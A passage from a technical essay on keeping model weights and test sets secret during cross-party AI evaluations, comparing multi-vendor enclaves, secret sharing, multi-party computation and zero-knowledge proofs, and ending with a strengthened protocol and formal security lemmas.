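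Each group creates its own random key for each user. The phone and the group jointly compute a function of the PIN and that key, and the group learns neither the PIN nor whether it was correct. The phone needs the results from all three groups to rebuild the encryption key. Each group deletes its key for a user after a fixed number of attempts, so an attacker cannot try every PIN.

If we write Broken for a compromise of one vendor's enclaves and the cloud that runs them, the exception clause changes like this:

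```
before:  Broken('SGX')
after:   Broken('SGX') & Broken('SEV-SNP') & Broken('Nitro')
```

Even after all three breaks, the attacker still has to guess the PIN, but can make unlimited guesses. The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, and a recovery takes 365 milliseconds. Because recovery requires all three groups, losing any one of them can make the key unrecoverable. Signal accepts this risk and would discard every secret in the system before exposing one. When Connell and colleagues published their paper in 2024, Signal had rolled out part of SVR3 to millions of users and was still deploying the rest.

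The benefit depends on the enclaves being compromised independently. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong et al., 2026) assumes that each type of enclave requires a different exploit. That is doubtful for physical attacks, since TEE.fail extracted keys from both Intel and AMD machines with the same method. Against an attacker with physical access, the three cloud companies probably protect Signal's users more than the three chip designs do.

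TeeDAO also deals with an attacker who breaks different types of enclave at different times. Its members regularly replace their pieces with new random pieces of the same secret, and old pieces do not combine with new ones. They use attestation results and vendors' revocation lists to remove compromised machines.

### Why weights are harder to split

In Signal's system, the user's phone reconstructs the key, which the user is entitled to see. In an evaluation between rivals, nobody may see both *w* and *t*. If an enclave reassembles them to compute the score, an attacker who breaches that enclave gets both, however carefully the parties stored the pieces.

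The alternative is secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on pieces of the inputs without reassembling them. Each machine can add its pieces locally, but multiplying two secret values requires the machines to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications per token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

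*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects that private computation on a 70-billion-parameter model would be 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation. Each token would require 18 to 58 GB of communication. For an evaluation of 100,000 tokens, data transfer alone would take 17 to 54 days over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Xu and colleagues measured an overhead below 18% for TeeDAO, but only relative to multi-party computation without TeeDAO.

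Secret sharing remains practical for keys used only for signing. The host could split its identity key across enclaves from three vendors, which would sign jointly without reassembling the key. LeakId would then require breaking several of the enclaves.

### Repeating the run or proving the result

The parties could instead run the whole evaluation on both Intel and AMD hardware and accept the score only if the two results agree. An attacker would then need a full breach of both machines to produce a false score. But each machine holds *w* and *t*, so a read breach of either exposes them, as Schnabl and colleagues warned about their own audit.

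By the definition above, this is a trade-off, not graceful degradation. It makes sense if the parties fear a false score more than a leak. They must also run the computation twice, and either specify the arithmetic exactly or allow a small difference between the results, because different processors can round numbers differently. An attacker who controls one machine can still block the result by forcing a disagreement.

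Zero-knowledge proofs can protect the score without trusted hardware. The developer commits to its weights *w*, runs the tests *t*, and proves that the score came from those weights without revealing them to the evaluator. However, the developer has to know the tests to construct the proof.

Proving used to be prohibitively slow, but it has quickly become faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. The earlier zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds on a newer H100, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. Sable is about as fast on some models but does not yet hide the weights.

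At those rates, proving 100,000 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 59 hours with zkLLM and 65 minutes with FlashProve. The second figure is optimistic for long documents because FlashProve's measurements used contexts of 1,024 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to commercial model services, where the provider publicly commits to fixed weights before any proof.

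*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute. The method commits to a model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part for checking. Its proofs contain some of the model's weights, so it does not suit a developer who wants to keep the weights secret.

The parties could also generate a zero-knowledge proof inside the enclave. The enclave would keep both inputs secret while it worked correctly, and the proof would ensure that the score was computed correctly even after a full breach. The published timings do not include enclave overhead.

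| Arrangement | Secrecy of *w* and *t* fails after | A false score requires |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave, with sound keys | A read breach | A full breach |
| Two vendors' enclaves, each running the evaluation | A read breach of either | A full breach of both |
| Three vendors' enclaves computing jointly, all needed for secrecy | A read breach of all three | Full breaches of all three, if the protocol detects cheating |
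| One enclave that also produces a proof | A read breach | A break of the proof system |

### The strengthened worked protocol

The strengthened version combines the single-enclave measures. The parties choose a neutral host and list its machines, pairing each processor's identifier with that machine's identity key. They also set a minimum firmware version and forbid migration. The protocol then runs as follows:

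1. The developer signs and sends *n*, *a* and a commitment to *w*. The evaluator signs and sends *n*, *b* and a commitment to *t*. These values, together with a hash of all earlier sessions, form the session description *d*.
2. The enclave receives *d*, generates *ck*, and returns pk(*ck*) with evidence giving *m* and the hash of the word "key", pk(*ck*) and *d*. The host signs the same hash with the machine's identity key.
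3. Each party makes the three original checks and also checks the list, the identity signature, the firmware version and the migration policy. It then publishes a hash of the evidence.
4. Each party marks *n* as used, encrypts its input and the random value from its commitment to pk(*ck*), and signs the ciphertext together with *d*.
5. The enclave checks the signatures and commitments and computes *s*. It signs the word "score", *d* and *s* with *ck*, requests evidence over the hash of the word "score", pk(*ck*), *d* and *s*, and erases *ck*.
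6. Each party accepts *s* only if the signature and the evidence are both valid and the evidence comes from the same machine as in step 3. It then publishes a hash of the complete record.

Let Exposed(*p*, *ck*) mark any leak or breach that gives the attacker *ck* before the enclave erases it. LeakId now names the machine, because each machine has its own identity key. The new exception clauses, again derived by hand, are:

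```
lemma strengthened_weight_secrecy:
  "All p k w #i #j. DevSent(p,k,w)@i & K(w)@j ==>
     (Ex q ck #l #r. DevSent(q,pk(ck),w)@l & Exposed(q,ck)@r)
     | (Ex q x #l #r. DevSent(q,x,w)@l & FullBreach(q)@r & #r < #l)
     | (Ex q x #l #r #v. DevSent(q,x,w)@l
          & LeakAtt(q)@r & LeakId(q)@v & #r < #l & #v < #l)"
```

lemma strengthened_integrity:
  "All p k d s #i. DevAccept(p,k,d,s)@i ==>
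     (Ex w t #j. Scored(p,d,w,t,s)@j & #j < #i)
     | (Ex #r. FullBreach(p)@r & #r < #i)
     | (Ex #r #v. LeakAtt(p)@r & LeakId(p)@v & #r < #i & #v < #i)
     | (Ex ck #r #v. k = pk(ck) & LeakAtt(p)@r & Exposed(p,ck)@v
          & #r < #i & #v < #i)"
```

Test secrecy uses the same clause as weight secrecy, but with *t* and EvalSent substituted. The integrity clause applies to both parties. It also covers agreement, because *d* fixes both inputs and the score depends only on those inputs. The run limit uses the same clause as in one_run_per_number. False measurements like those DDRop produced count as a leaked attestation key here, because they give the attacker the same evidence.

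A leaked attestation key no longer breaks any property by itself, even if it belongs to a listed machine. A leaked channel key still breaks secrecy but not integrity. Sealing keys and old files no longer matter. If the parties added a zero-knowledge proof of the score, they could remove every hardware compromise from the integrity clause.

These gains depend on a neutral host running the machine. If the developer runs it, the developer controls the identity key, so an attack that required both LeakAtt and LeakId now requires only LeakAtt, on a machine in the developer's own building. The evaluator would still benefit from the commitments and its own run count, but would have little protection against a developer who attaches a circuit board to the server to extract the attestation key.

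None of the single-enclave measures keeps *w* or *t* secret from a full breach during the run or from a read breach. The enclave must hold both inputs in readable form to compute the score, so an attacker who can see its memory can copy them. Multi-party computation would avoid this, but it is too slow for large models.

The evaluator can limit its loss by sending a different sample of questions for each run, so that one breach exposes only that sample. The developer can't limit its loss this way, because the enclave needs the whole model for every run.
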